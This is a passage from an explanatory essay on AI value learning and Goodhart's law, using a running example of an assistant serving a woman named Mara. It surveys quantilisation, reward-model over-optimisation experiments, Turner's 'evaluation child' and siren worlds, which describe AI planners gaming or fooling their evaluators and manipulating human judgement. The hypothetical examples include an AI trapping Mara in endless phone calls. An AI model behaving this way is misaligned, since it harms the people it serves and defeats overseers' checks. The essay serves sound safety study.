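These failures are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. In one, choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the measurement. Another, extremal Goodhart, can happen even if every past measurement was exact, because a relationship that holds over the familiar range may not hold outside it.

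Suppose Mara's friends have visited her between zero and three times a week, and she has been happier with each extra visit. The AI concludes that her happiness rises in proportion to the number of visits, v, but it actually follows v − v²/10. Between zero and three visits, the two formulas have a correlation of 0.99. Beyond that range, her happiness peaks at five visits, returns to 0 at ten and falls to −20 at twenty. An AI using the wrong formula would still make her happier if it could add only one visit, but if it could arrange twenty a week, it would arrange all twenty, because under that formula more visits are always better.

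Carlsmith sets out the general argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Among a limited set of options, a slightly wrong utility function may rank things much as the true one does. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger set, in which the correlation between the two rankings may disappear. If it does, you should expect the highest-scoring outcome to be worth about as much as one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worth very little to anybody. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. In Mara's case, it breaks down soon after the data run out.

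The writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one you take. If you stay on, the Red Line takes you to Richmond and the Green Line takes you to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Moral theories similarly give the same answer in ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor, but lead to very different worlds when someone follows them to the end.

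*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives a more practical example. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, getting what you want, or things like knowledge and friendship. The disagreement hardly matters today, because money, health and education help on all three accounts. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might create beings who feel constant bliss and have no friends or knowledge. That future would be close to ideal if a good life consists of pleasant experiences, but it would lose nearly all the value it could have had if a good life consists of things like knowledge and friendship.

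However, the AI's choice can be very different from the best one without doing much harm. Suppose Mara has 9 units to divide between comfort and friendship. Her true standard gives comfort a weight of 0.51 and friendship 0.49, but the value model swaps these weights. The AI will give her 9 units of friendship and no comfort, when her best outcome was 9 units of comfort and no friendship. By her true standard, the AI's choice is worth 4.41 and the best one 4.59, a loss of only about 4 per cent. The twenty visits are much worse because by that standard they are worth far less than what she already had.

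### When a means counts as an end

In the maze with chests and keys, an agent collected keys it didn't need because it had come to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible result.

The following example has the same structure as theirs. Each reunion with her old friends is worth 20 to Mara. Arranging one takes a tedious day on the phone, worth −1. After a reunion, an average of 98 ordinary days, worth 0 each, pass before her friends are ready to arrange another. An average cycle therefore lasts 100 days and gives her 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.19 a day.

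The AI has seen Mara willingly spend those days on the phone, so its value model scores each of them 1. Under that model, the normal cycle scores 21 points, or 0.21 a day. If the AI never lets the arrangements finish, she spends every day on the phone and the score rises to 1 a day. The AI chooses the higher score, so Mara spends the rest of her life arranging a reunion that never happens. Her true value is −1 a day, the lowest possible in this example.

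The error was small compared with the 20 points for a reunion, and the AI still ranked reunions far above phone calls. Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward (what it is worth in itself) from its value, which also includes what it is likely to lead to. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion between the two, however slight, produces this result if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

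They also explain how a common training method can cause the confusion. People watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which is better, and developers fit a reward function to the answers. People partly judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, but the method treats their answers as judgements of only what the clip shows. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and people foresee the consequences correctly, then with unlimited data the method learns value but treats it as reward.

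A similar error occurred in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function gave it points for being near the top, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues worry that an AI therapist could similarly keep repeating short exercises with a patient who has compulsions, because a cured patient would stop coming. They admit that their main theorem covers only the three-state example and that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

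### Near misses

Giving a value the wrong sign in the model can be worse than leaving it out. An AI that gives no weight to Mara's control will take it away only if doing so helps it achieve something else, but one that counts her control as bad will take it away even when nobody benefits.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes an error of this kind at OpenAI in 2019. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways that people rated highly, when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt.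 They were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt the training, much as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

The model could find the text people liked least only because it had a good measure of what they liked. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued more broadly in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018) that an AI with almost human values could cause more suffering than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. The paperclip AI would have little reason to create minds, but the other might create vast numbers of them because humans value conscious life. A small mistake about what is good for those minds could then cause enormous suffering. If he is right, improving a value model could make the outcome worse before making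 it better.

Whether an AI with almost the right values is worth the risk depends on how bad you think the alternative is. An AI with an unrelated goal might kill everyone, and people who regard extinction as about the worst possible outcome may prefer to risk the near miss. An AI with an unrelated goal could also cause suffering as a by-product, for example by simulating minds for its research.

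The case for better value learning also depends on the probabilities. Suppose an unrelated goal leads to an outcome worth 0, success is worth 100, and a terrible near miss is worth −1,000. If better value learning raises the chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent and the chance of the near miss from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, it adds 20 to the expected value and subtracts 10, so it is worth doing. If the near miss is worth −10,000, the same research still adds 20 but subtracts 100, so it does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, but Tomasik's argument is a good reason to check especially carefully for errors that would make an AI pursue what people hate.

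Yudkowsky has discussed one safeguard against sign errors. Designers could add a term to the utility function that makes a harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it, the worst thing in the world. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the world with paper instead of horrors. But the comparison loop would remove this safeguard, because an AI that compared its value model with Mara's judgments would find that she doesn't mind the paper and delete the term.

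### How fragile are human values?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values have many dimensions and that losing any one of several could make the future worthless. An AI that didn't understand boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that didn't value consciousness might make endless discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists boredom, consciousness and sympathy as the three qualities whose loss would do the most harm. On this view, human values combine like the product in Mara's table, where a zero for control makes the whole product zero.

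Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. Each removes a whole dimension of value, but a value model could also include every dimension and get the weights wrong. Suppose Mara's AI gives control half its proper weight. If value is the sum of the goods' square roots, the AI leaves her 1 unit of control and a true value of 5.00 out of a possible 5.20. If value is the product of the goods, and half weight means using the square root of control in that product, the AI leaves her 1.8 units and a true value of 23.3 out of a possible 27. Omitting control altogether reduced these values to 4.24 and 0.

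However, including every value isn't always enough. Suppose each unit of control adds one unit of value, and control can go below zero. An AI that gives control a tenth of its proper weight will then push it down to −41, leaving Mara with a true value of −31.

Grace has also compared values with faces. A face is complicated, and a small mistake such as a missing nose ruins it, yet programs that learn from photographs draw convincing faces, so perhaps AI systems can learn values equally well. The comparison is reassuring about an AI that does the sort of thing Mara would normally approve of, but less so about one that looks for whatever scores highest, because these programs try to produce typical faces. If you searched instead for the image that a face detector scores highest, you might get something no one would recognise as a face.

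Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument for fragility would also apply between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant lives inside a simulation, which are two of Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree about a great deal today. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If any small difference in values leads to disaster under extreme optimisation, most people would be terrible rulers by one another's standards.

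Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that people would converge on the same values after enough reflection. He also extends the argument to one person at different times. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may come away with slightly different values. If that happened to Mara midweek, a model of her that was perfect on Monday would be slightly wrong by Friday, and if slight errors were always fatal, even Mara couldn't safely choose her own future. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans with great power would do far better than a paperclip-maker, and he takes this as a reason to question parts of the argument, including the assumption that a single agent will optimise the whole future unchecked.

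Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a more moderate kind of fragility. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If so, a future can do well on all but one factor and still lose most of its value. In their simplest model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future better than 999 in 1,000 others is worth about 0.48. Fewer than 2 in 100 futures reach half of that.

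These figures measure how far a future falls short of the best possible one, not whether it is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures that miss most of the possible value would still be wonderful. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that one loss could leave the future worthless. People may also hit a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. A value model is an attempt to aim at a good future, but the AI will aim at what the model describes, even if that description is wrong.

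Diminishing returns are another reason for optimism, though Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that they often fail to make a good future easy to reach. If Mara soon has about as much comfort as she can enjoy, a plan that provides somewhat less than the maximum is almost as good for her. But suppose good things have diminishing returns and a person counts bad things separately. With enough resources, even a future that is almost entirely good may contain so much that is bad, in absolute terms, that it loses most of its value. Similarly, in the version of the example where Mara's control fell to −100, extra comfort and friendship brought her less and less, while each lost unit of control hurt as much as the last.

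The argument that a small error leads to an extreme choice is strongest when the value model leaves out something that nothing else can replace, or something that can get worse without limit, and the AI has enough power to exploit the omission. The argument is much weaker when the model gets the weights of some values slightly wrong and those values have diminishing returns. Until someone can tell which kind of error a value model contains, it makes sense to limit how hard the AI optimises for it.

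### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised a way to do this called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base policy, which gives each possible action a probability. For Mara, this could be the probability that a competent human assistant would take the action. The AI ranks the actions by its value model, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, the AI imitates the assistant. The smaller q is, the closer the AI comes to choosing the highest-scoring action the assistant might take.

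The method limits the harm from errors in the value model without anyone having to find them. Let D(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantiliser's. If q is 0.1, the AI keeps a tenth of the total probability and multiplies it by 10 so that it adds up to 1 again. In general, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do but the value model overlooks, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

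Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. Suppose one in 10,000 of the human assistant's plans would sign away Mara's right to make her own decisions, at a cost of 1,000, and the other plans do no hidden harm. Then the base policy's expected cost is 0.1.

| q | Highest possible chance of the disastrous plan | Highest possible expected cost |
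|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | certain | 1,000 |

A maximiser would choose the disastrous plan every time if the value model ranked it first. MIRI reports that quantilising is optimal among strategies that keep harm within the same limit. An AI told to settle for a good enough result might get it by building another AI that maximises. Quantilising may also avoid this problem, because a quantiliser would rarely build such an AI if the human assistant hardly ever would.

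A quantiliser loses more performance when the best plans are ones the assistant would rarely choose. If the assistant's plans score anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, they average 0.5. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 averages 0.95, so a maximiser could do only slightly better. But if the one plan that would transform Mara's life is so unusual that the assistant would choose it once in a million decisions, the same quantiliser has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it. People want powerful AI partly to find plans they would never think of, and a quantiliser will almost always miss those.

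Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. It holds when there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its score. If the only limit is on how much worse it can be, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers in three games, each with a faulty score or a trick the player wasn't meant to use. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so the optimiser made it lean over and fall. Quantilisers beat the full optimiser in all three games. Compared with imitation, they did substantially better only with the hopping robot when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. These results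 are less favourable than the abstract's claim that quantilisers outperformed the baselines.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers behave badly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose handing all of Mara's affairs to the AI takes nine steps, and the human assistant would take each one only one time in ten. The assistant would complete the sequence once in a billion tries. But if each step makes up the top-scoring tenth when its turn comes, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 is certain to take all nine.

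The AI could avoid this by quantilising over whole plans, which would limit the chance of that sequence to one in 100 million. But it would then need a reliable estimate of how likely a person is to follow each long plan, which is much harder to learn than how likely they are to take the next step. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter, who favours giving AI systems goals with diminishing returns, says how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

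## Will the AI search for plans that fool its model of the person?

A missing value affects the AI's scores for every kind of plan, but a model of Mara's judgement can also be wrong about particular plans. Suppose the model gives any plan a higher score when its description includes one of her late brother's jokes. How much this error matters depends on what the AI is trying to achieve.

If the AI's goal is for Mara to have good weekends, it will treat the effect of the jokes as a fault in its evaluator and correct for it. If its goal is a high rating from the modelled Mara, it has no reason to correct for the fault and will put a joke in every plan. Until it discovers the effect, it will book the same trains under either goal.

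Unlike an agent with a delusion box, which deceives itself, an AI that adds the jokes sees the world accurately. It doesn't change the model's code, and the modelled Mara does give the plan that rating.

### Two children and an imagined mother

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner illustrated the difference with a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. Suppose she can choose what he cares about. She could make him a "value child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an "evaluation child", who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. The evaluation child has a mental model of his mother and chooses the plan that model rates highest.

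At first, both children do their homework. Then the evaluation child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher marks to plans that keep him near the gym. He starts to work a little less and spend more time there. Once he is far more intelligent, he studies how the model works and finds that if he draws certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, it returns a mark of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. An equally intelligent value child would have no reason to look for those symbols, because drawing them wouldn't help him work hard.

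Turner's argument has five premises:

1. In many proposed designs, a planner suggests plans, an evaluator scores them, and the planner's goal is to get the highest score it can.
2. The planner can choose from an enormous number of plans. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100.
3. Human judgement has flaws that the right input can exploit, and so does any model of it. Some plans will therefore score higher than every honest plan, for reasons unrelated to what the score is supposed to measure.
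4. A sufficiently capable planner will find such a plan and choose it, because it has the highest score.
5. Designers won't be able to remove these flaws. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent.

Turner concluded that designers should stop building AI systems whose goal is a good evaluation. The argument holds even when the values are simple, since an AI with the goal of getting high marks for planting flowers would have the same incentive to fool its evaluator. He also applied the argument to any AI that picks the highest-scoring plan out of all possible plans, even if the evaluator is a formula.

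Other researchers objected that this argument is too broad, because some evaluators can't be exploited. For example, an evaluator could give a score of 1 to a single plan that its designers had written out in full and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this and limited his claim to cases where people want the AI to find a good plan that they couldn't have specified themselves. Mara would most want the AI's help in those cases.

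Giving the evaluator longer to think doesn't answer the argument either. Turner imagines a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years judging a single plan. Some of the plans the AI could show them would contain material that impaired their judgement and made them give the plan a huge score. Christiano's design might avoid this problem if the modelled person settled on a goal without seeing the AI's plans. But if she judges what the AI does, as she can in his version, the AI has a reason to choose actions that affect her judgement.

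### Futures that look good on inspection

Armstrong's "siren worlds" show what a misleading plan might look like if the evaluator inspected whole futures. He imagines an evil AI locked up so securely that it can only design possible futures for people to examine. If they approve of one, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI designs a world that seems irresistible to everyone who examines it. At first the world is strange and a little frightening, but the longer people study it, the more they seem to learn about their own values. The world also contains suffering, which the AI puts in parts too complex for them to examine.

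Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the story. The world it designed is still one of the possible futures, so a search through all of them for the one that best passes inspection could find that world without anyone intending harm. He developed the idea partly in response to the kind of search in Christiano's proposal.

He thinks a more common danger is a "marketing world", where all effort goes into looking good, though no evil is hidden. A world of puppets that constantly announced their happiness might pass inspection more easily than a world of really happy people, who don't keep announcing it in case someone is watching. In Hibbard's design, a model of present-day Mara tours each future and rates it. She could give a better rating to a future with smiling friends in every room she is likely to enter than to one in which her friends are sometimes tired or out.

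Armstrong suggests searching less. If the AI stopped at the first acceptable future, or chose one at random from those that passed, it would be unlikely to pick a siren world, because ordinary acceptable futures should be far more common. He also suggests choosing among futures that depend on a limited number of real decisions. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are only about 33 million futures to choose from.

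The right size for the search depends on how common acceptable and dangerous futures are, which nobody knows. Suppose one future in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search through 10^110 futures would almost certainly find an acceptable one and miss the dangerous ones. If the two kinds were equally common, no search size would make it likely to find one kind and miss the other. A smaller search is also safe only if nothing has already selected the options for passing inspection. Armstrong adds this condition to his example of the 25 decisions, which is no longer safe if one of them is whether to switch on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval.

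### The optimiser's curse

A planner can choose an overrated plan even if it isn't trying to exploit anything. Suppose every plan for Mara's weekend is equally good, but the evaluator adds a normally distributed random error to each score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI scores only one plan, the error is zero on average. If it scores several and picks the highest, it picks the one with the largest positive error, because the plans are otherwise equal. On average, the chosen plan's score is too high by about 1.5 when there are ten plans, 3.2 when there are 1,000 and 4.9 when there are a million. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

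Real plans differ in quality, so a high score is also evidence that a plan is good. Let V be a plan's true quality, X the evaluator's error and S = V + X the score. If V and X are independent and normal, and both average zero, then

expected V, given S = S × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any score is real. The AI will be disappointed by the plan it picks, but it still does better by considering more plans.

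This reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, fewer than one plan in a million has an error above 5. Suppose instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Then one plan in 100 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. This distribution is heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

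| Plans considered | Average overstatement if all plans are equally good, normal errors | True quality of the chosen plan, normal errors | True quality of the chosen plan, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

In the last two columns, plan quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With heavy-tailed errors, picking the highest-rated of ten plans still helps. But among a million plans, the largest error is typically above 1,000, while the best plan's true quality is only about 5. The AI therefore picks the plan with the largest error, which is no better on average than a plan chosen at random.

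In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results. They studied a common safeguard in language model training, which penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model behaves exactly as before and grows as it does things the original would rarely do.

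With heavy-tailed errors, the safeguard can fail completely. Suppose an AI behaves normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks a plan with an error above 1,000. This raises its average score by about 1 or more. Under the 1/x² rule, the divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.000001), or 0.007. If it instead picks a plan with an error above a million one time in a million, the gain is at least as large and the divergence falls to 0.000014. With normal errors, picking a plan with an error above 1,000 one time in 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 500, so a penalty would easily prevent it. Kwa and colleagues proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

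They also tested two real reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people would rate text. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and checked how often extreme scores occurred. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for texts that would get extreme scores. Using the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

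This is good news about those two models, but the researchers acknowledge that quality and error are probably not independent in practice. If an AI spends more of Mara's money making a weekend look good in the description, it has less to spend on the weekend itself. The researchers also warn that other sources of reward might have heavy tails.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 1, as Hibbard does, prevents enormous errors. But if many plans get the maximum score, some honest and some misleading, the limit doesn't help the AI tell them apart. Turner suspected that many of these plans would be bad.

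### Experiments with over-optimised reward models

Researchers can measure how far an evaluator's score diverges from the true score only if they know the true score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of the human and defined its scores as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as the imperfect evaluators. The smaller models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

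They optimised against each evaluator in two ways. One was to generate n answers and keep the one the evaluator liked best. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the evaluator's score kept going up. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score for the best-of-n method followed

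R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the evaluator. This formula peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao's team worked it out from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that if an evaluator's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the true score always rises with the evaluator's score, just more slowly. The optimiser's curse can't make the true score fall under those conditions. Since it did fall, the evaluators must have had errors of some other kind.

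Larger evaluators and more training data gave better results, but evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. When the researchers replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between the two scores hardly changed. This doesn't fit the simple picture in which a cleverer planner is better at fooling its evaluator. But both models were tiny by today's standards, and neither could study its evaluator as Turner's evaluation child does.

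Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. The researchers trained evaluators with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts, picking the best of up to 8,192 answers to each.

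The greatest true improvement an evaluator could deliver grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest evaluator, a formula proportional to the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while one proportional to M explained only 57.1 per cent. A formula based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. If the improvement is proportional to the square root of log M, doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

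Their theory explains why. The evaluator learns from comparisons only about the answers they cover and similar ones, so past a certain point it can't reliably guide further optimisation. A rough rule is to keep the KL divergence near log(p × M), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of them that bears on the question. Suppose Mara has made 3,000 comparisons. If they all bear on her weekend, the rule would let the AI pick the best of about 8,000 plans. If only one in 100 does, the limit falls to about 80. For a decision unlike any she has made before, p could be close to zero.

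The experiment used a reward model in place of real people, and its main results concern how high the true score peaks, not how far it falls afterwards. So it is better evidence of when optimisation stops helping Mara than of how badly it could hurt her.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give mathematical conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. They also observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed goal have been harmless, and that developers can usually fix the goal.

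### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with Turner that an AI might trick its evaluator, but disagreed that giving an AI values directly would avoid the problem. Somebody still has to put the values there, using information from people about what is good, and this can go wrong too. The mother might end up with an "almost-value child", who values difficult tasks that require hard work. He would keep enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades.

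Similarly, suppose developers want an AI to value diamonds and reward it whenever it seems to have made some. If they once mistake a picture it shows them for a real diamond and reward it, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. Mara's AI could come to value her saying she is pleased, because its trainers could observe that. It would then pursue this wrong value as hard as the evaluation child pursues his marks.

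Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect, because the AI doesn't optimise against them. He compares two students, one who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning. The first might practise exam technique, and the second might forget a quiz because she is reading about physics, but both will probably do well at school. Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on a person's decisions. Someone who likes sweets would still like them if you removed a few of those influences, such as the way her mouth waters when she hears the word. An evaluator, by contrast, has to be right about every plan the AI might find, because a single bad mistake could determine what the AI does.

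Shah replied that he was worried about an influence aimed at the wrong thing, such as pictures, which would then direct all the AI's intelligence, rather than about missing influences. He also doubted that a value-driven AI would avoid the conflict Turner described. An AI that values diamonds might discover a cheaper process that leaves impurities. To decide whether the product still counts as diamond, it would have to examine its own concept of diamond, and its search for efficiency would keep turning up borderline cases. Turner answered that the value-driven AI may come across errors but wants to avoid them, while the AI that wants high scores is looking for them. Shah said the second AI wants high scores, not errors as such, and would be equally satisfied with a plan that deserved a high score.

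Another participant argued that a design based on evaluations requires developers both to give the AI the intended goal and to build an evaluator it can't exploit, while a design based on values requires only the intended goal. Shah thought both tasks were difficult because people can't reliably judge the plans an AI produces. Developers who couldn't judge plans reliably during training would reward the wrong things and instil the wrong values, while those who could would already have a good evaluator.

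The two largely converged, agreeing that neither design was obviously better and that either would benefit if people could understand an AI's internal reasons for choosing a plan. The participant still preferred giving the AI values, because an AI that wants high marks is safe only while something outside it blocks the dishonest ways of getting them. Shah leaned slightly toward using an evaluator. People don't know exactly what they want an AI to value, so they may prefer it to follow a process for finding out, and he thought an evaluator made that goal easier to express.

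Experiments on training partly support Shah. Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model to evaluate its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula Gao's team used for reinforcement learning describes them well. But Turner's argument concerns what a trained AI is trying to do, not how its developers trained it, and these experiments don't show whether the models had come to value good answers or good marks.

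Turner's argument therefore applies most directly to designs in which the modelled Mara's rating is the AI's final goal. Its application is less clear when the goal is whatever the real Mara would endorse and the model only provides evidence about that. Such an AI would have a reason to correct for the jokes, since it would know that they change the model's ratings without making her weekends better. But the designers still have to define endorsement. If their definition includes approval she would give after reading a manipulative argument, the AI could seek that approval without misunderstanding its goal.

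### Can a better evaluator keep up?

Shah thinks that Turner asks too much of an evaluator. It has to be right only about the plans the AI can find, not about every possible plan. It could also examine all the reasoning behind a plan and the AI's training history, as well as the finished plan. If it saw only the description of Mara's weekend, it might rate the plan highly because of her brother's joke, but the planner's notes could reveal that the joke was there to raise the rating. Shah also expects a good evaluator to reject any plan that would make the AI much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

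Turner doubts that the evaluator could keep up. He thinks the common assumption that judging a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the planner knows how the evaluator works and is trying to get past it. In the reward-model experiments, better evaluators raised the peak, which supports Shah's view that they help. The results of Aouad's team suggest that this benefit grows slowly if it comes only from more comparisons. The team did not test an evaluator that could read the planner's reasoning.

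An evaluator can also allow for its own uncertainty. Suppose a familiar weekend scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a bizarre one scores 5 with an error variance of 9. If true quality has a variance of 1, the expected quality is 1.6 for the familiar weekend and 0.5 for the bizarre one, so the AI chooses the familiar one. This works if the variances are right. If the evaluator is wrongly confident about some bizarre plans, a wide search will favour those plans.

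### Several evaluators

Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces errors that they don't share. With four evaluators whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error halves, and the overstatement of the top-scoring plan among a million equally good ones falls from 4.9 to 2.4. But if half the variance comes from errors they all share, four evaluators only reduce the overstatement to 3.8, and adding more can't reduce it below 3.4.

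When errors are heavy-tailed, using the lowest of several evaluators' scores is better than using their average. Under the 1/x² rule, one plan in a million has an error above 1,000. If two evaluators err independently, they both make an error that large on only one plan in a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have reduced over-optimisation by combining reward models and by scoring uncertain answers pessimistically. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose study they cite, write in its title that such groups of models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

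The ten models of Mara would probably share many errors, because they would all learn from the same messages and payments. If this data contains no sign that she resents having decisions made for her, ten models are as likely to miss it as one. Searching for a plan that satisfies all ten makes this worse, because the planner will look for plans that exploit their shared errors. Evaluators built from different kinds of evidence, such as her diary, her friends' opinions and her later regrets, would be harder to fool all at once.

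### Values that guide the search

Turner's alternative is an AI whose values influence which plans it thinks about, so that it never searches for the plan with the highest score. He illustrates this with the value child's day at school. The boy's friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays with them he will daydream in his next lesson. This conflicts with his wish to work hard, so he looks for a way to leave and asks one of them about a maths problem. The boy compares only a few possible actions and never searches for the plan that would make him feel most hard-working.

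Turner expects an AI that can think about its own thinking to avoid lines of thought that might fool it. An AI that values Mara's friendships could predict that searching through millions of emotional appeals would probably leave it with a persuasive plan that did nothing for her friendships, so it would have a reason not to start the search. Turner has written a rough program for an agent of this kind. The agent begins with no plan, considers five changes at a time, and accepts one if it predicts that the change will lead to a better result.

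Shah pointed out that considering fewer plans doesn't by itself make an AI safe. Suppose Mara's AI proposes only three weekends, but its developers trained it for months to propose weekends that the modelled Mara rates highly. Much of the search for high ratings happened during training, so all three weekends may contain one of her brother's jokes. One critic added that the more widely any agent searches for good ideas, the more likely it is to find a plan it badly overrates, whatever its motives.

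Human behavior is some evidence for Turner's view, since most of us pursue friendships without looking for thoughts that would trick us into feeling popular. But people have little power to modify their own minds, and Shah suspects that if they could edit their brains, several would carelessly destroy themselves. Turner concedes that someone could still fool a value-driven agent by deliberately feeding it misleading information. His proposal gives a plausible reason to expect fewer self-inflicted errors, but his account of how such an agent would think is speculative, and his program leaves out much of what a working agent would need.

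## Does checking with the real person correct the errors?

Better evaluators and narrower searches still leave the decision to a model of Mara. An AI could instead leave it to Mara, who can answer questions, refuse a plan or switch the AI off. This is called deference, and it could catch errors that no amount of work on the model would reveal. But an AI that tries to get the highest score will defer only if deferring raises its score.

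### Assistance games

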